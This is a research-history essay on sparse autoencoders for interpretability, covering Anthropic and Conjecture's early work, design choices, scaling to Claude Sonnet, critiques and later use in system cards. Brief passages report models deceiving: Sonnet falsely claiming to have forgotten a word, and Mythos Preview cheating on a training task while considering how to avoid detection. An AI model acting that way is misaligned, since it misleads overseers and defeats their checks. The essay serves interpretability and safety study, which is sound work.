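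The reconstruction recovered 92% of the layer's contribution, measured against setting the activations to zero. Replacing the activations with their average already recovered 25%, so the figure is about 89% against that fairer baseline. Six of the first eight features he checked, excluding the very rare ones, seemed interpretable. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's ratings. He was surprised that about 92% of the features drew on many neurons and only 4% were close to a single neuron.

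About 60% of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he could not interpret them. Their encoder directions were almost identical, though their decoder directions were not. A second autoencoder with a different random start found the same encoder direction, so it looked like a real property of the language model. One reader suggested instead that these features were still dying. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so it dies more slowly as it fires less often.

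The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reached a similar conclusion and explained the shared direction as a side effect of the autoencoder's design. The rare features never came to represent anything useful, so training pushed them to fire less. Some neurons are weakly active on almost all text. Once the autoencoder subtracts its offset, these neurons provide a nearly constant input, and putting weight on them works like an extra negative offset. All the dying features therefore drifted towards the same neurons.

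Nanda also compared each feature's encoder and decoder directions. With tied weights, their cosine similarity would be exactly 1. In his autoencoder the median was 0.5, which he took as evidence against tying the weights.

An example in two dimensions shows why a feature's encoder and decoder directions might differ. Suppose two features have decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6). If only the second is active, with strength 1, a tied encoder gives the first a false reading of 0.8. An offset can suppress this reading only by weakening true ones as well. A separate encoder can detect the first feature with e₁ = (1, −1.33), which gives 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₂, but the cosine similarity between e₁ and d₁ is then only 0.6. Bricken and colleagues had seen this pattern in their base64 features, whose decoder directions were close together while their encoder directions tilted away from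 one another.

Members of the Pythia group disagreed about whether to tie the encoder and decoder weights. In the discussion under Huben's comparison, Aidan Ewart made much the same case for separate weights, but also warned that a more powerful autoencoder might find less meaningful features. Huben saw practical advantages in tying. If someone removes a feature's direction from an activation, a tied autoencoder then gives that feature a value of zero, and the change matches what the decoder had been adding. That match is lost when the encoder and decoder use separate directions. He thought the available measures of interpretability were too coarse to show which approach was better.

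### Which choices lasted

Later researchers mostly kept Anthropic's autoencoder but applied it to the residual stream, as the Pythia group had. Templeton and colleagues made this switch in 2024 for Anthropic's production model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they hoped using it would help with features spread over several layers.

Separate weights became the norm. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls them standard, even though it proposes a tied design to save storage. In tests on the residual streams of two models, Brzozowski and Chung found that tying reduced the number of dead features but worsened reconstruction. The Pythia group had instead reported no loss in the residual stream and more dead features in MLP layers, but the models, dictionary sizes and layers were different. Brzozowski and Chung propose a compromise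 in which a feature's encoder and decoder directions may differ but their inner product must equal 1, as it does for e₁ and d₁ above.

The right amount of separation seems to vary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.8 between encoder and decoder directions in autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, and a much lower average for Llama-3.1-8B. Nanda's figure of 0.5 therefore does not hold generally, though none of these averages is close to 1.

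Anthropic later dropped several parts of its 2023 method. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) keeps separate encoder and decoder weights and an offset on the output, but no longer subtracts that offset from the input. The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, but training can make the two differ. Decoder directions no longer need a length of 1, because the new penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction. The autoencoder therefore can't lower the penalty by shrinking a feature's strength and lengthening its direction to compensate.

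The team also stopped resampling, since fewer than 1% of features were dead by the end of training under the new recipe. Dead features were more common in the three larger dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained a month later, at about 2% of 1 million features, 35% of 4 million and 65% of 34 million. Some researchers still use the older method. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) follows the 2023 schedule, including its four resampling steps.

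## What each group knew of the other's work, and when

The two teams had a common starting point, since Elhage and colleagues had proposed dictionary learning as one remedy for superposition in September 2022. They also read and commented on one another's work, partly in private. The public record fixes these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2022 | Anthropic publishes its toy-models paper, with Tristan Hume among the authors |
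| December 2022 | Conjecture publishes its interim report and thanks Trenton Bricken for comments |
| January 2023 | Bricken joins Anthropic |
| 24 May 2023 | Anthropic announces that it is concentrating on dictionary learning, and thanks Sharkey's team for comments |
| By June 2023 | Bricken has replicated Conjecture's work at Anthropic |
| September 2023 | Cunningham's group thanks Adam Jermyn of Anthropic for feedback |
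| 4 October 2023 | Anthropic thanks four members of Cunningham's group for feedback |

### Bricken before he joined Anthropic

Conjecture thanked Bricken for commenting on its interim report, and ten months later he was the first author of Anthropic's paper. *Trenton Bricken CV* lists him as a visiting researcher at Berkeley's Redwood centre for theoretical neuroscience from September 2022 to January 2023, and then as a resident at Anthropic, so he was a Harvard doctoral student visiting Berkeley when the interim report came out. He may already have agreed to join Anthropic, since he started there within weeks.

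Bricken worked at Berkeley with Olshausen, the pioneer of sparse coding. He knew about dictionary learning independently of Conjecture, and his own experiments had come close to the sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), his doctoral dissertation, includes the study of noisy images that he wrote with Olshausen and others. The study's networks were autoencoders with one hidden layer of up to 100,000 neurons. Besides noise, Bricken tried an L1 penalty. He held every weight vector at length 1, which he found crucial to stop the network from escaping the penalty. Most of the neurons in the L1 networks also died.

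Anthropic's autoencoder later used the same penalty and the same fixed length for dictionary entries, and had the same trouble with dead units. The image study came out in 2023, so Bricken may have run the L1 comparison before or after he read Conjecture's draft. Either way, he could have come to the method through neuroscience.

In the introduction to his dissertation, Bricken writes that the technique "builds directly on work around sparse coding" from research on how the brain represents images, and he does not mention Conjecture there. This is weak evidence about what prompted the work in early 2023, because he wrote it more than two years later and would naturally emphasize that origin in a thesis about brains and machines.

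### Hume's comment and the early project

Tristan Hume wrote in a public comment on the interim report that his team at Anthropic had been working on "very similar things". Anthropic had published nothing on dictionary learning since the toy-models paper, so this was the first public sign that it was pursuing the idea in practice.

The statement of contributions in the October 2023 paper supports him. Bricken and colleagues write there that Hume led an early version of the dictionary-learning project before handing it to Tom Henighan. At least seven members of the team, including Hume and Bricken, tried both classical methods and sparse autoencoders on toy problems and on small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Much of this work was an attempt to find a way to measure whether a dictionary was right, the same problem that led to Conjecture's three checks.

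The same statement credits Bricken as the person who "initially implemented and advocated for sparse autoencoders" as a way of doing dictionary learning. He had already read Conjecture's report when he arrived at Anthropic in January 2023. If Hume's team had a working autoencoder before he arrived, "initially" can only refer to the later project, and Anthropic had the method without any help from Conjecture. If the team did not, the method was brought into the company by one of the few people outside Conjecture who had seen its results early. The statement has no dates, and the people who wrote it were dividing credit among colleagues, so they had no reason to specify which happened.

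### Anthropic's position in May 2023

Conjecture did little with its early lead. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, the post that released the April slides, Sharkey's team said it had not had much time for the project.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) is a set of informal notes, which the team asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In it, Bricken, Hume, Henighan and four others wrote that several months of ad hoc experiments had persuaded them that quick attempts would not solve superposition. They were now concentrating on dictionary learning and building the infrastructure for a large, systematic study. They hoped either to find superposition in real models or to gain a strong reason to doubt that this way of decoding it works. They said Sharkey's team had also investigated the approach and had given them helpful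 comments.

The notes cite Conjecture in three other places, one of which concerns the number of features. Anthropic's researchers described the interim report's heuristics but thought the number was still not obvious, and proposed a heuristic of their own. They wrote a table of activations A as the product of a sparse code S and a dictionary D, and measured how much information it takes to write down S and D. They sorted the entries of each matrix into 100 bins and added up the surprisal of every entry, which is −log₂ p for an entry in a bin that holds a share p of the entries.

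Sparse codes contain little information by this measure. A code with 1,000 entries takes about 81 bits if 10 entries share one non-zero bin and the rest are zero, but about 469 bits if 100 entries are non-zero. A bigger dictionary can make the code sparser, but the numbers that define each new direction add to the total information. The best balance should fall at the true number of features, and it did on synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where plots of error against total information "bounced" at the right dictionary size.

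To confirm that these were also the best dictionaries, the team used MMCS and credited Sharkey and his co-authors with introducing it. Anthropic was thus using Conjecture's metric to test an alternative to Conjecture's heuristics. The dictionaries in this experiment came from a classical algorithm, not an autoencoder.

The choice between classical dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders was still open. In a separate note, Henighan and Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, listed worries about classical dictionary learning, including that it might return features that are not the model's own. They concluded that these worries favoured "the kind of sparse autoencoder setup explored by Sharkey et al." But they had found autoencoders more fragile and more sensitive to their settings. They wanted a method that was as constrained as an autoencoder but trained as reliably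 as the classical algorithms.

This document is the most informative in the record because it dates from before anyone knew which method would succeed. It shows that by May Anthropic had trained autoencoders and knew Conjecture's work well, but had not yet settled on the method that made Anthropic famous.

The last citation is in a list of outside research, where the team also recommended the dictionary that Yun and colleagues learned for BERT in 2021. Anthropic therefore had at least one precedent besides Conjecture's work for applying dictionary learning to a transformer.

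### From May to October

Bricken also replicated Conjecture's work inside Anthropic. Cunningham and Riggs Smith knew this when they posted their own replication of the synthetic test in June. A replication is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, because it means someone at Anthropic spent time working on Conjecture's set-up. But Bricken's replication could have been quick, since the team already had its own synthetic tests.

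No public record shows when Anthropic chose the autoencoder. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) covers memorisation in toy models, attention heads and the features that would matter most for safety, such as ones for deception or planning, but it does not mention dictionary learning. The team may have been holding its results back for the paper.

By October, Bricken and colleagues had chosen the fragile method, the autoencoder, and they give two reasons. One, that the encoder's weakness is useful, is close to the worry from May. The other, that an autoencoder copes easily with very large datasets, is new, and it makes sense given that the team had learned over the summer how much the amount of data mattered. They call their autoencoder similar to Sharkey's, but do not write that Conjecture's results led them to choose it.

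Some of the differences between the two autoencoders can be traced to their sources. Anthropic's autoencoder, unlike Conjecture's, subtracts an offset from its input. Bricken and colleagues added the offset because the autoencoder failed to reproduce the bounces from their May experiment without it, and they credit the idea to observations by Marius Hobbhahn. Hobbhahn, another outside researcher, had extended Anthropic's work on toy models and found that some networks shift their data to avoid the ReLU's threshold.

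The origin of resampling is less clear. Bricken and colleagues credit it to Bricken and Adly Templeton, but Sharkey had described a related trick of Peigné's in the public discussion under the April post. Bricken's earlier research may also be a source, at least for the step that clears the optimiser's memory. He had found that Adam, the optimiser used here, keeps updating inactive neurons from an out-of-date average and produces large jumps when they fire again.

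Anthropic's researchers also followed the work of Cunningham's group closely. They compared their features for German text and title case with those Riggs Smith had found in Pythia. Huben had reported in June that features fell into two groups according to how well they matched those in another dictionary, and Anthropic's researchers suggested an explanation.

The two groups exchanged comments before publishing. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, one of the main contributors to Anthropic's paper, for feedback on earlier versions of theirs. Anthropic's acknowledgements name Cunningham, Riggs Smith, Huben and Ewart, but not Sharkey, their only other co-author. They also name Olshausen.

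The groups seem to have shared little technical detail in these exchanges, or shared it too late to matter. Cunningham's group published without a remedy for its dead MLP features, although Anthropic had a working one by then, and Anthropic never added the Pythia paper's comparisons with PCA and ICA.

Anthropic had announced its direction in May, and two of Huben's co-authors knew of Bricken's replication by June. Huben's recollection in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* is slightly at odds with this, since he wrote that he believed both teams were "pleasantly surprised" to find the other working along similar lines. Perhaps the surprise came earlier, or was about how similar the results were. Huben also wrote that both teams had followed Sharkey's lead, but that he didn't know how directly the interim report had inspired Anthropic.

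### The credit statement

In their section on related work, Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". They add that they themselves were exploring it only as one of several approaches in parallel. The May notes support this account. Giving this credit also went against their own interest, because they could have stressed Hume's early project instead to claim priority.

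The statement credits Conjecture with seeing sooner than Anthropic that the sparse autoencoder deserved full attention, but not with inventing it. The introduction describes the outside reports as having "independently investigated" the sparse autoencoder in response to the toy-models paper. On this account, Anthropic raised the question and both sides came to the same tool.

The same passage mistakenly describes Conjecture's language model as a one-layer transformer. Both of the models that Sharkey's team studied had six layers. The one-layer model was Anthropic's own, so somebody may have confused the two. The mistake is small, but it makes the earlier work look more limited than it was. A reader could think that Conjecture had tried the same experiment on the same kind of model, when it had tried a deeper one and got poor results.

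### Three readings

One reading is that the groups arrived at the method independently from a shared source. The toy-models paper gave anyone who took it seriously a reason to try dictionary learning, and an autoencoder with an L1 penalty was a standard tool. Hume's comment fits this reading, as do Bricken's image experiments and the phrase "independently investigated". A reader of Huben's comparison similarly called it a case of multiple discovery in which no single team was critical. This reading explains the beginning of Anthropic's project well, but not the whole project, because by May the team was using Conjecture's metric and had received Conjecture's comments.

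The other extreme possibility is that Anthropic took the method from Conjecture. The sequence of events gives this some support, since Bricken read the report in December, joined Anthropic in January and argued for autoencoders there. When Henighan and Olah discussed such autoencoders in May, they described them as the kind Sharkey had explored, though that may have been only a courtesy to the team that had published first. This explanation also fits badly with Hume's comment, and with the fact that Anthropic's team still had serious doubts about autoencoders five months later and was running its own synthetic tests with a classical algorithm.

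The documents best fit an account in which Anthropic started independently and Conjecture later influenced its direction. Anthropic had its own reasons to try dictionary learning and was already doing so. Conjecture then gave it a metric, comments and a public demonstration that a simple autoencoder could recover known features. That demonstration was directly relevant to Anthropic's dilemma, because the main doubt about such a weak method was whether it would work. This account is also the most natural reading of the credit statement.

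It is harder to say how strong this influence was. Anthropic might have dropped its classical algorithms anyway once it tried to train on billions of activations, and its published reasons were enough to justify doing so. But a team struggling with a fragile method may also have persisted because it knew that others had got it to work, and researchers seldom record that kind of encouragement in a paper.

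Private records could narrow down what each group knew and when. The date of the first autoencoder in Anthropic's code would show whether it preceded Bricken's arrival, which is the main difference between the accounts of independent invention and adoption. Bricken's comments on the draft report would show whether he was learning about the method from Conjecture or already knew it. Messages from the summer of 2023 might show why the team stopped worrying about fragility, and whether the replications by Cunningham's group played a part. Cunningham has worked in both groups, since he later joined the Anthropic team and wrote with Templeton and others about how to train dictionaries.

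<!-- Note for the editor: S4 and the two background pages with the interim report's comment thread are copies of the post that the tool refused at the Conjecture section ("not to be used", not to be sought elsewhere). Nothing I have seen lifts that, so I did not draw on them. The thanks to Bricken and Hume's words "very similar things" come from your brief. Missing as a result: the date of Hume's comment, his list of what Anthropic had and had not tried, and Sharkey's retrospective. The date and the list bear directly on the three readings, so please add them if these copies may be used. -->

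## Scaling to production models and what the method has proved worth

By the end of 2023, researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find readable features in a one-layer transformer and in small Pythia models. Nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues showed that it did by training three dictionaries on residual stream activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time.

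### Choosing the size of the dictionaries

A run this large takes too much compute to repeat with many settings, so the team trained a range of autoencoders using less compute and fitted scaling laws, which are formulas for how training results change with the amount of compute.

The compute needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. A fixed amount of compute can train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer, and one combination gives the lowest loss. The best numbers of features and steps both grew as powers of the compute, with features growing somewhat faster. For example, with invented exponents of 0.6 for features and 0.4 for steps, 100 times more compute would allow about 16 times as many features and 6 times as many steps. The team used this analysis to set the length of the largest run, and extrapolated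 its learning rate from a similar trend.

| Dictionary entries | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 12 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many live features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

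Scaling laws of this kind predict the training loss, which is only a proxy for how interpretable the features are. Templeton and colleagues found that a low loss usually came with interpretable features. But when they tried a different sparsity penalty, their numerical measures improved while the features became harder to interpret, and they could not explain why.

### What the features did

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, in several languages. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

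Another feature responds to errors in code. It fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero. A third feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers, even when a function does so only by calling another function.

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers clamped them, fixing a feature's strength at a chosen value whatever the text. If a feature has direction d and strength f on the text, clamping it to c adds (c − f)d to the activation. With the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. With the code-error feature at three times its maximum, it produced a made-up error message for a program with no bug. With the addition feature at five times its maximum, it wrote that a function multiplying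 1 by 2 would return 3, and that the function adds its inputs.

These results are good evidence that the directions affect the model as their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because activations never get that large on ordinary text.

The researchers also estimated which features mattered for a given answer. They computed the gradient of the model's preference for one next word over another, then multiplied the gradient's component along each feature's direction by that feature's strength. For the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the two features that contributed most to favouring "sad" over "happy" represented wanting to be alone and sadness. The estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the effects of switching features off, a method that takes much more computation.

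Robert Huben, a co-author of the Pythia paper, welcomed the work but objected to how Anthropic named its features. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), he estimated from Anthropic's own chart that at least 90% of the bridge feature's activations are weak, and that a typical activation has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had argued that strong activations matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most. That is a reasonable defence when the features are used for steering, but not when they are used for detection. Huben pointed out that an alarm triggered by any activation of the code-error feature would give too many false positives, while one with a high threshold would miss some real errors.

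### Eight months on, the same architecture

Huben also thought the architecture was "almost identical" to what both teams had used eight months earlier, except that the dictionaries were much wider. It still had one hidden layer, a ReLU, separate encoder and decoder weights, and an L1 penalty. The Pythia group had mostly used two features per dimension and Anthropic eight. He estimated that Sonnet's smallest dictionary had 30 or more per dimension, though Anthropic keeps the model's width secret.

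He was right about the architecture, but his comparison of widths omits Anthropic's largest dictionary of 2023, which already had 256 features per dimension. Anthropic had changed the training recipe more, by dropping resampling and no longer requiring dictionary entries to have a fixed length.

Most of the new work was engineering. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, notes on a discussion among the company's researchers, contrasts the method's simple mathematics with the difficulty of running it. Earlier autoencoders fitted on a single graphics card, but the new ones had to be split across many. A reader of Huben's post guessed that Sonnet's residual stream had about 8,200 dimensions. If so, the largest autoencoder had about 550 billion weights, which would need more than a terabyte of memory even at two bytes each.

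Some of this engineering has since become routine outside the large laboratories. In *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes modifying a fast system for running language models and collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. In 2024, though, only Anthropic could have done this experiment on Claude, because nobody else had access to the model's activations.

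OpenAI reached a similar scale at almost the same time. Leo Gao and colleagues released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) in June 2024, a year before its conference publication. They used the top-k activation function, which avoids shrinkage and removes the need to tune a sparsity penalty. They also found clean scaling laws and trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. The method is meant to explain what a model does, but when GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations, its predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

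### What the dictionaries missed

Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. A dictionary with N live features had an even chance of having a feature for a concept that made up slightly less than one in N words of the training text. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features for the same chance.

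This would take an extremely large amount of compute. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of features. Compute is proportional to features times data, so it grows with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all of a model's features, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had. Conjecture's first estimate had raised the same concern about a far smaller model.

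A dictionary can capture a concept without having a single feature for it. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", for example, could together identify New York City, but that is little help to someone looking for a New York City feature.

Huben tested whether important features recur across dictionaries of different sizes. He took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from the smallest dictionary and found counterparts for only 7 in the largest. The features for phishing, betrayal and spying were among the 15 without a counterpart. He matched features by reading short descriptions, so the count is rough, but it fits the later finding that retraining from a different random start changes many of the features. According to the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare ones vary.

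Templeton and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and added that a feature might be spread over several layers, which a dictionary for one layer cannot fully capture. They also had no objective way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. *EIS XIII*, a critique published the same month, accused Anthropic of overselling its results in the name of safety. It described the work as illustrative examples and cherry-picked demonstrations, and said Anthropic had yet to show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other methods on practical tasks.

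### Simple probes do better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which included Neel Nanda, compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a linear probe, which classifies an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

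The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

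The autoencoder computes its features from the activation, so it can lose information but cannot add any. A classifier trained on the features can do better than one trained on the raw activation only if the features make the information easier to use, which should help most when labelled examples are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), tested this on 113 datasets, in settings with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Classifiers using the features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent gain.

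Feature absorption is one reason why features make poor detectors. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not fire on "short" because a feature for that word fires instead. The specific feature's direction has absorbed part of the general one, so one active feature can represent what would otherwise take two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Training a probe on labelled words does not reward it for leaving out "short" in this way.

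### Random baselines

Other researchers questioned whether readable features show anything about the model. The 2025 study of transformers with random weights found that features from those transformers scored about as well in automated interpretability tests as features from trained models, across model sizes and layers. The usual measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder rather than the model. One version kept the decoder's random starting directions and trained only the rest of the autoencoder, so those directions could not have been learned from the model. In text classification using the five best features, versions with a frozen encoder or decoder came within 3% to 8% of fully trained autoencoders. A version whose decoder could move only slightly from its random start matched, and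 sometimes beat, a standard autoencoder at preserving the model's predictions.

A dictionary can score well without containing a model's true features, so the scores don't show that it has found them. This is a more serious problem than the random-transformer result, which is partly explained by the single-token features that Bricken and colleagues had found after shuffling their model's weights. Their test on next tokens did distinguish the original model from the shuffled one.

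Features can also become easier to describe without becoming more useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a change to training in which the autoencoder no longer has to represent one dominant direction in the activations. On Pythia-1.4B, a score for how well descriptions predict the most important features rose from 0.551, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.732. When the two scoring models swapped roles, it rose only from 0.669 to 0.743. But when the researchers used the features to classify text in four tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every model.

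### The case for discovery

Defenders of the method reply that its strength is finding concepts nobody thought to test for, rather than known ones. After training a dictionary once, researchers can search it for such concepts. Yun and colleagues had wanted this advantage over probes in 2021.

Templeton and colleagues gave the example of a feature for internal conflict, which they would not have thought to build a probe for. They asked Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its input, and Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten it. The feature was active just before the answer. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

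They also made probes from the same few examples they had used to identify some features. They could not interpret any of the probes, and most failed to steer the model, even where the features had succeeded. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's result, since the probes had far less data and the task was different. The team wrote that they did not yet know whether the features' advantage would matter in practice.

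Barez and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. They recommend probes and other supervised methods for concepts that researchers have already identified, and treat sparse autoencoders as designed for open-ended exploration. DeepMind's team also kept them as one tool among several. The defence is sound, but it means giving up the hope, still possible in 2024, of a complete inventory of a model's concepts with a reliable alarm for the dangerous ones. It leaves sparse autoencoders as a way to generate hypotheses that other methods then have to confirm.

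Discovery is also harder to test than detection, because there is no list of unknown concepts to check the results against. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) and found that differences in design and evaluation made it hard to judge how effective the method is.

### Sparse autoencoders in Anthropic's safety reports

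Anthropic kept using the method. With each model it releases, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card in February 2026, it tried out autoencoder features and two newer methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

The features played a larger part in the investigation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in its *System Card* of April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a reader's notes on that card, describes an autoencoder trained at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a version saved late in training. Researchers used gradients to find the features that most affected a given action. The features' labels include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

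Later cards continued to report on the models' internals. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses that the model recognises some reckless actions as transgressive while it is taking them. The card's summary doesn't attribute this finding to any one method, so it supports the study of model internals in general more than sparse autoencoders in particular. The November card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on white-box analysis, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's continued use of features suggests that its researchers find them helpful, but this is weaker evidence than DeepMind's comparison, because a team that has already built the tools may keep using them even if simpler ones would do.

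In June 2026, Anthropic's researchers described two problems with the features. An autoencoder gives a separate result for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations to read. Many of the features are also "boring", because they concern grammar or particular words. For Opus 4.6, the team had tried to isolate the relevant features by comparing contrasting prompts.

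Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, working through the company's fellowship programme, averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. If 100 features are active on each token, a turn of 500 tokens produces 50,000 feature activations with the usual method and 100 with theirs. They trained both kinds of autoencoder on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest features from the usual autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the turn-averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

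Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two sets of features, and 77% of the time it preferred the turn-averaged ones as a complete description of a turn. When asked to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. So averaging makes a transcript easier to summarise but loses detail. The team called these results preliminary.

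### Newer tools

Some of the newer methods are variations on the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder has the same sparse hidden layer, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features help explain what the layer computes. A cross-layer transcoder extends this to the whole model by letting a feature in one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. Researchers use it to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to one another and to the model's answer. These graphs were one of the two newer methods in the Opus 4.6 card.

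Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced all the MLP outputs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder's reconstructions, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. To get an exact match on a given prompt, researchers must correct for the reconstruction errors and copy the attention patterns from the original model.

Other tools don't use a dictionary. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, from May 2026, presents a method that trains Claude to describe its own activations in words rather than as a list of features. In one case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the descriptions showed it considering how to avoid detection. The method also helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages. Activation oracles,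 the other newer method in the Opus 4.6 card, are models trained to answer questions about activations.

These methods spare researchers the work of labelling millions of features, but they face some of the same doubts. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI agents given tools for reading activations, including activation oracles, predicted a model's behaviour in altered situations no better than agents given only the transcripts. Another study found that a program can pass the standard tests for descriptions of activations without access to the model's activations, much as random transformers had passed the tests of features.

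### The worth of an earlier start

The value of an earlier start depends on how useful the method has proved. If the independent researchers of 2022 and 2023 saved the field some months, they gave it earlier access to a tool for exploring models. Sparse autoencoders have not become a reliable detector of dangerous behaviour.

The value of the early work also depends on which later techniques count as the same method. Transcoders and attribution graphs kept the autoencoder's sparse hidden layer, so if the early work hastened the autoencoder, it probably hastened them too. That is harder to argue for written descriptions of activations, which need no dictionary and rely on language models much better than those of 2022. If such descriptions replace features, the early work will have hastened a stage of research that lasted only a few years.

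If DeepMind's team was right that the field over-invested in sparse autoencoders, some of the people drawn in by the early results would have been more useful elsewhere. But starting early also let researchers find the method's weaknesses sooner, and the public code and dictionaries let people outside Anthropic find them too.

<!-- Note for the editor: the pages for this section did not include the DeepMind post of March 2025, "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" or the random-transformers paper. What the section tells of their designs and results comes from general knowledge, as do the June 2024 date and the "tenth of the compute" figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder and the February 2026 date of the Opus 4.6 card. Please check these against the originals. The Mythos Preview details rest on third-party notes, not on the card itself. -->

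## How much time the independent work saved

Lee Sharkey has estimated that Conjecture's interim report sped up the research agenda by between 0.1 months (about three days) and 4 months. He was estimating how much longer researchers would have taken to reach the same point without the report, not how much work it saved anyone. Four months is nearly as long as Anthropic took between announcing its focus on dictionary learning in May 2023 and publishing its results in October.

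The range is forty-fold because the answer depends on choices that nobody outside Anthropic could observe. If the report had between a 5% and a 50% chance of changing what Anthropic did, and the company would otherwise have lost between one and four months, the expected saving is between 0.05 and 2 months. That range is also forty-fold, though neither guess is unusually vague.

Sharkey was judging his own work and had also co-written the Pythia paper that built on it, which is a reason to doubt the top of his range more than the bottom. But he knew more than most outsiders because he had exchanged comments with Anthropic's researchers, and someone intent on claiming credit would hardly have allowed that the work might have saved only three days.

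### Effects on Anthropic

The report would have mattered most if it led Anthropic to switch from classical dictionary learning to autoencoders. The timing fits, since Trenton Bricken had commented on the report before he argued for autoencoders at the company. But Anthropic also had its own evidence. In the discussion under *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Aidan Ewart wrote that Anthropic had found autoencoders to work better than dictionaries based on FISTA, the iterative solver that Yun had used on BERT, even though FISTA reconstructed the activations more accurately at the same sparsity. A team that ran this comparison would have learned which method to use without Conjecture's help, so the report is more likely to have affected when Anthropic switched than whether it did.

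Anthropic would still have had some results if it had stayed with the classical methods for longer. By May 2023, its researchers had already found sparse decompositions of activations that suggested simple hypotheses on inspection. They weren't convinced that these were the model's real building blocks, but they had the same doubt about autoencoders in 2024.

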